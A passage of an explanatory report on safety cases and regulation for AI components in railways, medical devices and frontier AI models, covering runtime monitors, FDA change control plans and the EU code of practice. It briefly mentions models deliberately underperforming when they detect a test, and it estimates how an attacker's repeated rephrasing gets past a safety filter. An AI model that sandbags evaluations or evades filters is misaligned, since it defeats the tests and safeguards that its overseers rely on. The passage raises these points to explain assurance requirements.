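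The argument also excludes deliberate attacks on the detector. According to the paper, the project's risk analysis found such attacks extremely unlikely, and the paper's method requires experts to approve this reasoning. EN 50716 treats such attacks as an unsolved problem. A developer can legitimately argue that a general problem does not matter for a particular train, but the assessor should ask for evidence about who might attack the detector and how.

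### What the project could not demonstrate

In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report the lessons from the project. Its example safety case covered only certain functions and AI issues. They identify suitable methods or documentary evidence for 17 of the 22 concerns on the project's list. They judge one irrelevant, on the grounds that obstacles such as people will not change much during a train's lifetime. The project could not demonstrate that it had mitigated the other four.

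| Concern | Why it remained open |
|---|---|
| Gap between synthetic and real data | Ways to measure the gap exist, but the authors know of no publication that shows it is small enough |
| Unreliability in unusual situations | Developers need methods to identify these situations and to recognise unfamiliar ones during operation |
| Uncertainty in the model's outputs | The project did not address it |
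| Changes in the data over time | Monitoring methods exist, but the project had not applied them to the train |

Seventeen out of 22 overstates the progress, because some of the 17 depend on the four that remain open. Lack of robustness is among the 17, but the proposed tests rely on artificially altered images. Good results in simulated fog are weak evidence of robustness in real fog unless someone can show that both affect the detector in the same way.

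The project generated much of the evidence automatically, so a developer could regenerate it after each retraining, but people still have to review design decisions and interpret some of the measurements. Zeller and Schnitzer caution that the list of concerns may be incomplete and recommend that each project add its own.

Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, such as a straight track in light rain at dusk. The developer would write requirements for each part, check that the training data cover it and test the detector there. This would restore some of the traceability that EN 50716 requires. Thomas and Conrad expect such measures to bring a learned component to roughly Basic Integrity, or perhaps slightly higher. Most safety-critical uses need a higher level, so other parts of the system would have to provide the remaining integrity.

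### Checking the answer instead of the model

EN 50716 allows this arrangement. Well-separated parts of a system can have different integrity levels, and the table does not advise against machine learning at Basic Integrity. The standard also recommends a "safety bag" at SIL 1 to 4. This is a runtime monitor on a separate computer that ensures the main computer's actions are safe, even if they are not correct. A developer could therefore use a learned detector at Basic Integrity and build a conventional monitor to a higher level.

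*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains why a useful monitor is difficult to build for perception. It must be simple enough to verify, intervene whenever there is danger, and not intervene without good reason. Suppose the monitor uses a laser scanner to look for obstacles in snow. If it brakes for every nearby reflection, it will brake for snowflakes, but if it ignores scattered reflections, it may also ignore a fallen branch. To tell them apart, it needs sophisticated perception of its own, which is again hard to verify.

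The solution relies on answers often being easier to check than to find. The main controller, which may use machine learning, proposes an action and submits a "certificate" with evidence that the action is safe. To justify continuing ahead, for example, the controller selects laser reflections from beyond the car's stopping distance and leaves out those from snowflakes. Each reflection shows that nothing blocked the laser beam on its way to that point. The scanner signs its data digitally, so the controller cannot invent readings.

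The monitor then checks three things:

- every point is beyond the stopping distance
- the points extend across the whole lane
- the gaps between them are small enough

If all three hold, no object both wider and taller than the gaps can be within the stopping distance. If the controller chooses the points badly, the certificate will fail and the monitor will block the action.

Jackson and colleagues built this for a one-tenth-scale model car. The monitor took 32 lines of code, which they proved correct by hand, compared with 2,162 for the controller. When they used confetti to represent snow, the monitor let the car continue if the way was clear. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. The monitor found gaps in the evidence and rejected the certificate.

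#### A monitor for trains

Henon presents a similar proof of concept for trains. A neural network looks for clear track in the image from one camera. A conventional safety controller then uses a second camera to check that both rails are visible and parallel, are 1,435 mm apart, and have plausible curves and slopes. If so, the controller calculates how far the clear track extends; otherwise it reports a distance of zero. The network was trained on only 650 images from a train simulation game and was about 90% accurate, but the safety argument places no requirements on it.

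That argument depends on the assumption that only clear track can look like two correctly spaced rails, which the checks Henon describes are not enough to justify. For example, a camera centred three metres above straight, level track could see both rails without a break past a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide standing midway between them. The controller also needs to check the space between the rails, and the space above and beside them where a branch or a lorry could block the train.

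### What a monitor cannot check

A monitor can guarantee only the property it checks. The laser certificate deals with size and shape, so it cannot distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock. It can also miss a tall but very thin object. Jackson and colleagues still have to trust the sensors, the brakes and the low-level controls, because the monitor depends on them.

Gaps between laser beams are a greater problem for trains than for cars because trains have longer braking distances. Two beams one degree apart are separated by about 1.7 metres at a range of 100 metres, but by 14 metres at 800 metres. A person could easily stand between them. A train would need much denser measurements than a car, or would have to travel more slowly.

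The method also requires a result that someone can justify with evidence. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it does not suit a single network that converts sensor data directly into driving commands, because such a network has no intermediate result to check. A developer who wants to use a monitor must therefore design the learned component to output something verifiable, such as the position of the rails.

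Signals are harder to handle than clear track, because the train must detect any that are present. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) uses a monitor to check the signs that a shunting locomotive's perception system reports. This can give strong confidence that a reported sign is real, but other measures must handle signs the system misses.

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) tested the approach on a simulated train. It also tested a safety shield, a separate protective layer that used the known positions of signals. Adding certified control to the shield unexpectedly gave worse results than the shield alone. The checker rejected many correct detections of stop signals, and the train could still run past a signal that the perception system missed.

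The train stops when the monitor rejects a claim that the track is clear, but it loses a reason to stop when the monitor rejects a correct report of a stop signal. It would be safer to require evidence that the train may proceed and stop it whenever that evidence is missing, though this causes more needless braking. Stopping can also be the dangerous choice, as in EPSF's example of a fire beside the track. The developer still has to argue in the safety case which action is safest when the monitor rejects the evidence.

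## How do medical device rules combine required processes with justified arguments?

The two main safety standards for medical software are ISO 14971, which covers risk management for all medical devices, and IEC 62304, which covers the lifecycle of their software. Both prescribe activities and records but contain no technique tables, so they don't grade machine learning as EN 50716 does for railways. The manufacturer decides how much risk is acceptable and has to justify that decision to an assessor, usually the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States or a notified body in the EU. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national government has designated to assess products.

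### Required activities and self-chosen limits

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer must write a risk management plan, identify hazards, and estimate each risk from the severity and probability of the harm. The standard gives no number for acceptable risk, so the manufacturer compares each risk with the criteria in its plan and reduces any that exceed them. To reduce a risk, it must consider a safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and finally warnings and training. It must then evaluate the residual risk of the whole device and keep collecting information after the device goes on sale.

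Suppose a classifier flags chest X-rays with signs of a collapsed lung so that a radiologist reads them sooner. If 1% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, the classifier misses 5% of those, and one in 50 of the missed patients suffers serious harm from the longer wait, the risk of serious harm is one in 100,000 X-rays. One manufacturer might accept that rate while another sets its limit at one in a million, and both could conform to ISO 14971. An assessor can still object that a limit is too lax or that the one-in-50 figure is a guess.

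If a risk exceeds the limit and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it further, the manufacturer may argue that the medical benefits outweigh it. EU law narrows this freedom by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. This leaves less room for arguments about cost than the British ALARP test does.

IEC 62304, a 2006 standard amended in 2015, prescribes more work for more dangerous software, which it divides into three classes as amended. Software is in Class C if it could contribute to death or serious injury, and in Class B if the worst outcome is a lesser injury. Class A software cannot lead to an unacceptable risk once the manufacturer accounts for safety measures outside the software.

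| Activity | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write software requirements | Required | Required | Required |
| Design the architecture | Not required | Required | Required |
| Write a detailed design for each unit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Verify each unit | Not required | Required | Required |
| Test the complete software | Required | Required | Required |

The IEC 62304 software safety classes resemble safety integrity levels, but they determine which activities a manufacturer must carry out, not which techniques to use. For example, the maker of a Class C device must verify each software unit but may choose how. This works for the code that loads an X-ray and runs the network, but it works badly for the network's weights, which depend on training data that the standard barely covers.

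A newer specification, IEC PAS 63621 (2026), covers the data. BSI describes six stages: setting data requirements, then planning, acquiring, developing, supplying and disposing of the data. Development is a continuing cycle because patients and clinical practice change, so a once adequate dataset may become inadequate. The specification also covers the data a device analyses in use and sets extra requirements for some kinds of machine learning, including supervised learning.

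A manufacturer must define a data quality model, which lists relevant characteristics such as accuracy and completeness. The specification refers manufacturers to other standards for definitions and measures. The maker of the X-ray classifier would therefore have to consider whether its images are complete, but would decide for itself how many should come from portable bedside scanners. BSI sells the document, so its praise for this flexibility deserves some caution.

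### Why the FDA asked for safety cases for infusion pumps

The best-documented use of safety cases for medical devices involves drug infusion pumps, which run on conventional software. According to the FDA's *White Paper* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with these pumps from 2005 to 2009, including injuries and deaths. Manufacturers conducted 87 recalls, 14 of them in Class I, the category for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

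A software fault in one pump sometimes registered a single keystroke as two, so an extra zero could multiply the dose by ten. Other pumps did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. The problems occurred across manufacturers and types of pump. The FDA attributed many of them to poor design and engineering, and concluded that dealing with them case by case had not worked.

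Most infusion pumps reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its pump is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new pump is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. In draft guidance in April 2010, the Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers present this evidence as a safety case.

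#### What the guidance requested

The FDA issued the final guidance in December 2014. It describes the familiar structure of claims, arguments and evidence, and leaves the format to the manufacturer. It also names four hazards that every safety case should address:

- errors in delivering the drug, such as the wrong dose or rate
- the wrong drug
- biological or chemical contamination
- physical injury, such as an electric shock

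Eight further tables give examples of more specific hazards and their causes, such as a pump placed so high above the patient that the drug flows in by gravity, or warnings so frequent that users ignore them. The agency presents the tables as a starting point and expects manufacturers to look for other hazards in their own designs. The tables therefore work much like the prompts in UL 4600.

The guidance calls for the manufacturer to argue that its hazard analysis is complete and to justify the criteria it used to judge each safety measure. It also recommends tracing every hazardous situation to at least one measure verified and validated in the final design. FDA reviewers check the arguments against reports from pumps already in use, and the agency may inspect the factory before it clears the pump.

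The 2014 document is still non-binding guidance, although in 2010 the agency intended to turn the draft into a regulation requiring manufacturers to follow it or do something equivalent. A manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the underlying law.

#### Did the safety cases help?

Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reported an FDA official's view that manufacturers' first attempts at writing assurance cases had not been particularly successful. The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says* reported that Richard Chapman, who headed the FDA branch that reviewed the pumps, said the cases were slowing submissions down.

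The agency then evaluated a pilot of 30 submissions made between April 2010 and August 2012. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that with safety cases, more pumps gained clearance and fewer manufacturers withdrew their submissions. Manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but the agency's own review time did not change significantly. These results don't show whether the pumps became safer. More pumps may have gained clearance because manufacturers found and fixed more hazards, or because they explained the same pumps better. The published summary gives no figures for these effects.

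How much work a safety assurance case takes is also disputed. FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), which supports the request for official approval to collect the information, estimates 112 hours per case, or $7,280. One commenter estimated 560 hours for an experienced team, based on ten hours for each of the 56 hazards in the draft guidance. Another informally surveyed manufacturers and found an average of 12.83 person-months, or about 2,000 hours at 160 hours a month. The FDA kept its own estimate, partly because other rules already required manufacturers to identify hazards and gather much of the evidence. If so, the 112 hours cover only arranging that material into an argument.

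Recall figures do not establish whether patients benefited. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) covers 70 Class I recalls from 2001 to 2017. The annual number peaked in 2013 and then gradually declined. This could reflect better pumps, but the agency had also begun inspecting all 20 registered manufacturers in November 2011, and inspections can cause a temporary surge in recalls by revealing old faults. The study was not designed to test the guidance and has no comparison group of similar devices without safety cases.

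Pumps also remained a common source of recalls, accounting for 10 of 32 FDA device recalls in 2020, according to *Sustained Reduction in Intravenous Pump Turnaround Time Using Lean Methodology*. The agency said in 2014 that it did not intend to publish or tabulate the results of its request for safety cases, so outsiders have little chance of resolving the question.

### Safety cases that pass from manufacturer to hospital

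A pump or classifier that is safe in the manufacturer's tests can become dangerous in a hospital that connects it to the wrong network or uses it on different patients. ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025), a technical specification (ISO/TS 81001-2-1), therefore covers both the manufacturer, which writes an assurance case for its product, and the hospital, which extends that case to cover its own equipment, staff and procedures.

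The specification has only four core requirements for an organisation that develops an assurance case. The organisation must define at least one goal, justify its choice of top-level goal, give arguments that link the goals to the evidence, and provide evidence that the goals have been met. The specification adopts a six-step method and a standard notation, but allows other approaches. An optional annex contains a pattern for AI. An assessor can quickly confirm that the four elements exist, but has no fixed test for whether the evidence is strong enough.

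Britain's National Health Service already combines required processes with justified arguments. Its standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of health software to keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organisation that deploys it. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, who approves the safety case. These officers bring medical knowledge that a software engineer may lack, but they work for the organisation whose safety case they approve, so they are not independent assessors.

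NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds medical considerations to AMLAS, the York method for learned components. It recommends involving clinicians in four of the six stages, from defining the component's role to testing it in practice. Engineers can measure whether the X-ray classifier finds 95% of collapsed lungs, but a clinician is more likely to know that a doctor under pressure might treat an unflagged image as normal. A missed flag would then create a new danger instead of just failing to help the doctor.

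NHS Digital also warns manufacturers against assuming that old records from the target hospital are unbiased. The hospital's equipment, staff and patients have changed over time, and each change may have biased the data. After deployment, the manufacturer and the hospital must agree who monitors the model and who manages changes to it. The guidance advises asking for clear evidence from any manufacturer that claims it can monitor safety without the hospital's help. It does not prescribe performance measures, because the right balance between missed cases and false alarms depends on the clinical task.

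### Authorising changes before they happen

Retraining a classifier may change how it performs on every kind of patient. Under the ordinary American rules, a manufacturer must make a new submission to the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This protects patients from harmful updates but delays useful ones. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes without a new submission.

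FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three components:

- The description of modifications specifies the planned changes and the performance the changed device should have.
- The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with criteria for passing.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

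The FDA (2025) reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same title and basic structure. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission. A plan can cover both manual and automatic updates, but it cannot be a general licence to improve the product. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) notes that the agency wants only a "limited number" of specific modifications.

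Although the guidance is non-binding, the plan has legal force once the agency authorises it. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device will generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the government can then seek its seizure or a court order against the company. The manufacturer has in effect written a prescriptive standard for its own product and used a safety argument to get it accepted.

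#### Retraining an X-ray classifier

Blue Goat Cyber, a company that advises device makers on cybersecurity, has published an example plan for a classifier that flags images for urgent review. The type of neural network stays fixed, but the manufacturer may retrain it on new images, which two board-certified radiologists must label. The manufacturer may also adjust the threshold for flagging an image, as long as the software still flags images from at least 92% of patients with the condition (its sensitivity) and leaves unflagged those from at least 75% of patients without it (its specificity).

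Suppose the maker of the collapsed-lung classifier adopts these limits for every retrained version. Its test set contains 400 X-rays that show a collapsed lung and 1,600 that do not.

| | Current version | Retrained version | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs flagged | 380 of 400 (95%) | 372 of 400 (93%) | At least 92% |
| Other images left unflagged | 1,280 of 1,600 (80%) | 1,440 of 1,600 (90%) | At least 75% |
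| False alarms | 320 | 160 | At most 400 |

The retrained version passes, and the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. It halves the false alarms but misses 28 collapsed lungs instead of 20. The manufacturer and the FDA decided that such a trade-off was good for patients when they agreed on the plan's 92% minimum. If the new version had flagged only 364 collapsed lungs (91%), the manufacturer could not have released it under the plan, however few false alarms it produced. Lowering the minimum would generally require another submission.

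The table below separates the rules that bind the manufacturer after authorisation from the arguments it has to make beforehand.

| Component | Fixed after authorisation | Argued beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retraining on new images, with the same type of network and the same medical purpose | Why these changes are specific enough to assess in advance |
| Modification protocol | Two radiologists label each image, and the new version must reach both limits | Why 92% and 75% are safe, and why the test images represent the patients |
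| Impact assessment | The measures that the manufacturer has promised to take against each risk | Why the benefits outweigh the risks, and why the tests would catch a harmful update |

#### How a harmful update could pass

A clear limit can make a weak argument hard to notice. With only 400 relevant images, an observed sensitivity of 93% is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 90% to 95%. If the limit is 92%, the new version passes when the plan compares only the observed score with the limit, but fails when the plan requires the whole range to be above it.

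A good average can hide a poor result for one group, as with the pedestrian detector that missed wheelchair users. Suppose 40 of the 400 collapsed lungs appear on images from portable scanners, and the new version flags 25 of those and 347 of the other 360. Its overall sensitivity is still 93%, but its sensitivity on portable images is only 63%. The FDA expects a device to remain safe and effective across all intended patients and settings, and recommends testing it on data from hospitals that did not supply the training data.

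Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by chance. A version with a true sensitivity of 90% has about a one in ten chance of scoring at least 92% on 400 images. If the manufacturer trains ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three. A good protocol would therefore limit how often the manufacturer can use the test set, or require fresh images for the final test.

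Some plans judge each new version of the software against the previous one. Jha's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* describes a version of an FDA example in which a manufacturer retrains patient-monitoring software to reduce false alarms and sets in advance how much worse the new version may perform. If each version may be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 95% to 90% without any single update breaking the rule. A fixed minimum, or a comparison with the original version, would prevent this.

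The FDA reviews the plan but not each update before release. The manufacturer must run the tests, record the results in its quality system and decide whether the change is consistent with the plan. If the manufacturer later submits a new version of the device, the FDA does not intend to reassess changes made under the plan. Because the FDA relies heavily on the manufacturer to do this properly, it can refuse a plan if the manufacturer's quality system has serious failings.

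### Recalls and missing clinical evidence

Most AI devices in the United States, like most infusion pumps, reach the market through comparison with a predicate. Two studies indicate roughly how much clinical evidence these devices have and how often they have problems.

Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), searched for published clinical validation of 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised and found none for 226 (43%). Researchers had tested 144 devices on existing patient data and 148 prospectively, on data collected after the study began. Only 22 devices had a randomised trial, which assigns patients or doctors to use the device by chance. These figures exclude any evidence that manufacturers may have given the agency but never published.

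Lee and colleagues matched 950 authorised AI devices with the FDA's recall records in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) in 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, with 109 events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls mainly affected devices without reported clinical validation.

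The study cannot establish that clinical trials would have prevented these recalls. Publicly traded companies made just over half the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recall events, perhaps because they sell more units, offer more complex products or monitor them better. The FDA's list of AI devices also includes whole scanners, so some recalls may concern a part unrelated to AI. Recall numbers can also be low because nobody is looking for faults.

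The early recalls nevertheless suggest that the evidence required for clearance often doesn't reveal problems that appear soon after hospitals start using a device. The predicate system may contribute, because a manufacturer can often show substantial equivalence with laboratory tests and existing images, without studying how doctors use the software. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) traced the predicates of cleared AI devices and found that more than a third of the devices descended directly from one that didn't use AI.

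Such a predicate can support claims about the medical purpose and perhaps set a minimum level of accuracy, but it provides no evidence about how a neural network will perform on images from an unfamiliar scanner. Railway applicants face the same difficulty when they try to compare an obstacle detector with an existing system. The FDA, however, accepts the comparison and asks for extra performance data to cover what the comparison leaves out, so those data provide most of the protection for patients.

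The FDA has tried to clarify its expectations about the data. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes recommendations on validating performance and testing how people use the device. It also contains an example of a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits. A hospital could at least learn from a published model card for the X-ray classifier that the manufacturer had never tested it on portable scanners.

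### How the EU AI Act applies to medical devices

The AI Act adds requirements to the EU's existing rules for medical devices. It classifies a device as high-risk if AI is the device itself or one of its safety components, and a notified body must assess the device. The manufacturer must meet requirements for risk management, data, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Most of these requirements set goals. For example, the training data must be sufficiently representative, and the manufacturer has to show the notified body that it is.

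The Act also allows something similar to an American change control plan. A system that continues to learn after it goes on sale does not need a new assessment for changes that the manufacturer specified in advance and the notified body assessed at the start.

These high-risk requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027, but the European Commission has proposed postponing it until the necessary standards and guidance are in place, according to the regulatory consultancy Donawa. HealthAI's *Translating the EU AI Act into Action* (2026), which draws on expert discussions and 20 consultations, found that harmonised standards were incomplete and that notified bodies had too little capacity.

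A separate Commission proposal, published on 16 December 2025, would go further by removing medical devices from the Act's high-risk regime, as Medical Device Network reported. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains that this would exempt devices from most of the Act's requirements. The Commission would instead update the safety requirements in the medical device regulations to take account of the Act, and could adopt its own detailed technical requirements, called common specifications.

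Industry groups argue that the device regulations already require manufacturers to demonstrate safety and performance, so a second set of rules would add cost without making devices safer. This is plausible for risk management, where ISO 14971 already requires most of the work. It is less convincing for training data, because the device regulations barely cover it and IEC PAS 63621 appeared only in 2026. If the Commission moved the Act's data requirements into the device regulations, manufacturers would have one set of rules and one assessor, but would still have to argue that their images represent the patients.

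## What do the rules for frontier AI developers prescribe, and what do they leave to argument?

Besides its rules for high-risk systems, the AI Act has imposed obligations on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The strictest apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California has its own law for the companies that build these models, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

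Unlike a stop-sign detector, a frontier model has no single task and no operational design domain. The same language model may explain chemistry to a student, write software for a bank and advise someone planning an attack. The developer therefore cannot derive safety requirements from a description of what the model is for. The rules focus on a few kinds of severe harm and rely heavily on policies that developers write themselves.

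### The parts of a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, developers use these frameworks to specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. They also explain how they will test for those capabilities and how the results will affect decisions about development and release. The example in this table is invented.

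| Part | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | What ability would make the model too dangerous without extra protection? | Giving people with basic training substantial help in making a biological weapon |
| Evaluation | How will the developer find out whether the model has this ability? | Novices attempt a harmless simulation of the work, half of them with the model and half without |
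| Required safeguard | What protection does a model above the threshold need? | Filters that block dangerous requests, and stronger security against theft of the model |
| Decision | What happens if the protection is not ready? | The company delays the release |

A capability threshold works somewhat like a safety integrity level, because a more dangerous capability calls for stricter protection. A committee wrote the levels in IEC 61508, but each AI company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. A framework is therefore a prescriptive standard that a company writes for itself. Its value depends on how specific it is and whether anyone checks the reasoning behind it.

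### What the EU code fixes

The AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The current cut-off for these models is more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025). Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), whose safety and security chapter covers these models.

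The code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A developer that does not sign must demonstrate compliance with the Act another way. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, even for signatories.

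The Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Most of the code's fixed duties concern documents and deadlines. A developer must adopt its framework at least two weeks before it releases a model. Within five business days, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. It must reassess the framework at least once a year. It must submit a Model Report on each new model by the release date, and generally update the report every six months for its most capable models. It must keep technical documentation for ten years after release and incident records for at least five.

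The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement.

| Consequence of the incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

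An official can check all of this by comparing dates. The code's list of security measures is almost as prescriptive. Developers must, for example, keep a register of every device that stores an unreleased model's weights and use at least 256-bit encryption where appropriate. A developer that departs from a listed measure must find an alternative that achieves the same objective. Samwald and colleagues describe the outside attackers that a developer must plan for as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

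The measures against misuse and misbehaviour are much less specific. The code requires "appropriate" safety mitigations and gives examples, such as releasing the model gradually or filtering its outputs. This is probably because computer security has decades of accepted practice, while nobody has a comparable list of methods that reliably prevent a language model from helping an attacker.

The code often requires methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond current best practice. This avoids a problem with tables of techniques, which keep old methods in place until a committee revises them. But a developer cannot look up which methods qualify, and may disagree with the AI Office about whether a new type of test is now state of the art.

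### How California and New York differ from the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the bill digest on CalMatters, it requires a large frontier developer to write, implement and publish a safety framework. The law firm Fisher Phillips contrasts it with an earlier bill that would have imposed strict liability on developers. SB 53 does not prescribe a testing regime or require a "kill switch".

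The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition specifies the size of the harm but sets no limit on its probability. Developers have to explain how they assess whether a model could cause such a catastrophe and what they will do about the risk. Brookings, a US think tank, describes the approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation.

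New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act close to SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version omits a requirement for third-party audits but keeps a stricter deadline for reporting incidents.

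| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary way to comply with binding law, which the Commission can now enforce | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Reporting of serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours |
| Publication | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The framework and transparency reports | The framework and transparency reports |
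| Left to the developer to justify | Acceptable risk, capability tiers, safety margins and adequate mitigations | Thresholds for catastrophic risk and adequate mitigations | Thresholds for catastrophic risk and adequate mitigations |
| Who can challenge the developer | The AI Office | The state attorney general | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the state attorney general |

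New York's law could become more prescriptive without new legislation, because the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under it. The department can also accept federal requirements as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Under SB 53, a developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer's promises about future updates become binding. But the FDA has to authorise such a plan and can reject one that is too vague, whereas no Californian official has to approve a frontier framework before it takes effect.

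This gives companies a reason to write cautiously. A company could be fined for breaking a promise to stop training a model above a certain threshold, but a court could enforce almost nothing in a promise to "consider" stopping. Publication creates some pressure to make firmer promises, since journalists, customers and employees can compare them across companies.

### A biological risk from identification to release

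Suppose a company that has signed the EU code is about to release a new model. One of its concerns is that the model might help somebody make a biological weapon. The company and its numbers are invented, but the steps come from the code.

When identifying risks, every signatory to the code must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks. It then describes scenarios in which each risk could lead to harm, but decides how many to write and how detailed they should be.

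To analyse a risk, the company must test the model, work out how the risk could lead to harm, and estimate the probability and severity of that harm. It may express the estimate in words, such as "moderate", so two companies could use the same word for very different probabilities. Its testers must be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in its risk scenarios. They must also guard against the model deliberately performing badly when it detects a test.

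The company recruits 60 novices for a harmless simulation of laboratory work. Six of the 30 who work without the model succeed (20%), compared with nine of the 30 who use it (30%). The model appears to raise the success rate by ten percentage points.

**Acceptance.** For this risk, the code requires measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company has to justify where it sets them. Suppose its next tier begins when a model raises the novices' success rate by 25 percentage points. If the measured increase is ten points, the true effect could still reach that tier, because with so few participants the 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to +32 points.

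The code requires a safety margin for such uncertainties but does not specify its size. One company might accept a measured effect below 25 points, while a more careful one might require the whole interval to lie below 25. With 240 participants and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −1 to +21, and the model would meet the stricter test.

If the company concludes that the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the risk again. The safeguards must withstand users who try to defeat them, but the code sets no required success rate. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker who rephrased a dangerous request 200 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. To justify a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests, the company would therefore need to test it against persistent attacks, or show that it detects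 and blocks people who make them.

The company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, as necessary, until they are. In the Model Report, it must justify its conclusion in detail, describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and explain how it made the decision. These are the main elements of a safety case, although the code does not use the term.

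#### Who judges the justification?

The company makes the first judgement. The code generally requires it to have independent evaluators test the model too, and to include any reports available from them. The evaluators can say whether the novices did better with the model, but the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, it may go ahead without one as long as it allows for the additional uncertainty.

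The company gives the AI Office its full justification by the time the model goes on sale. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can first submit a shorter interim report that includes its reasons for proceeding, then the complete report up to 15 business days later. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model in either case. An offshore oil operator needed the British regulator to accept its safety case before a new installation could start work.

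The AI Office can still challenge the company afterwards, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a recall. A recall is a serious sanction for a model that customers use over the internet, because the company can switch off access, but it is nearly useless once people have downloaded the model's weights.

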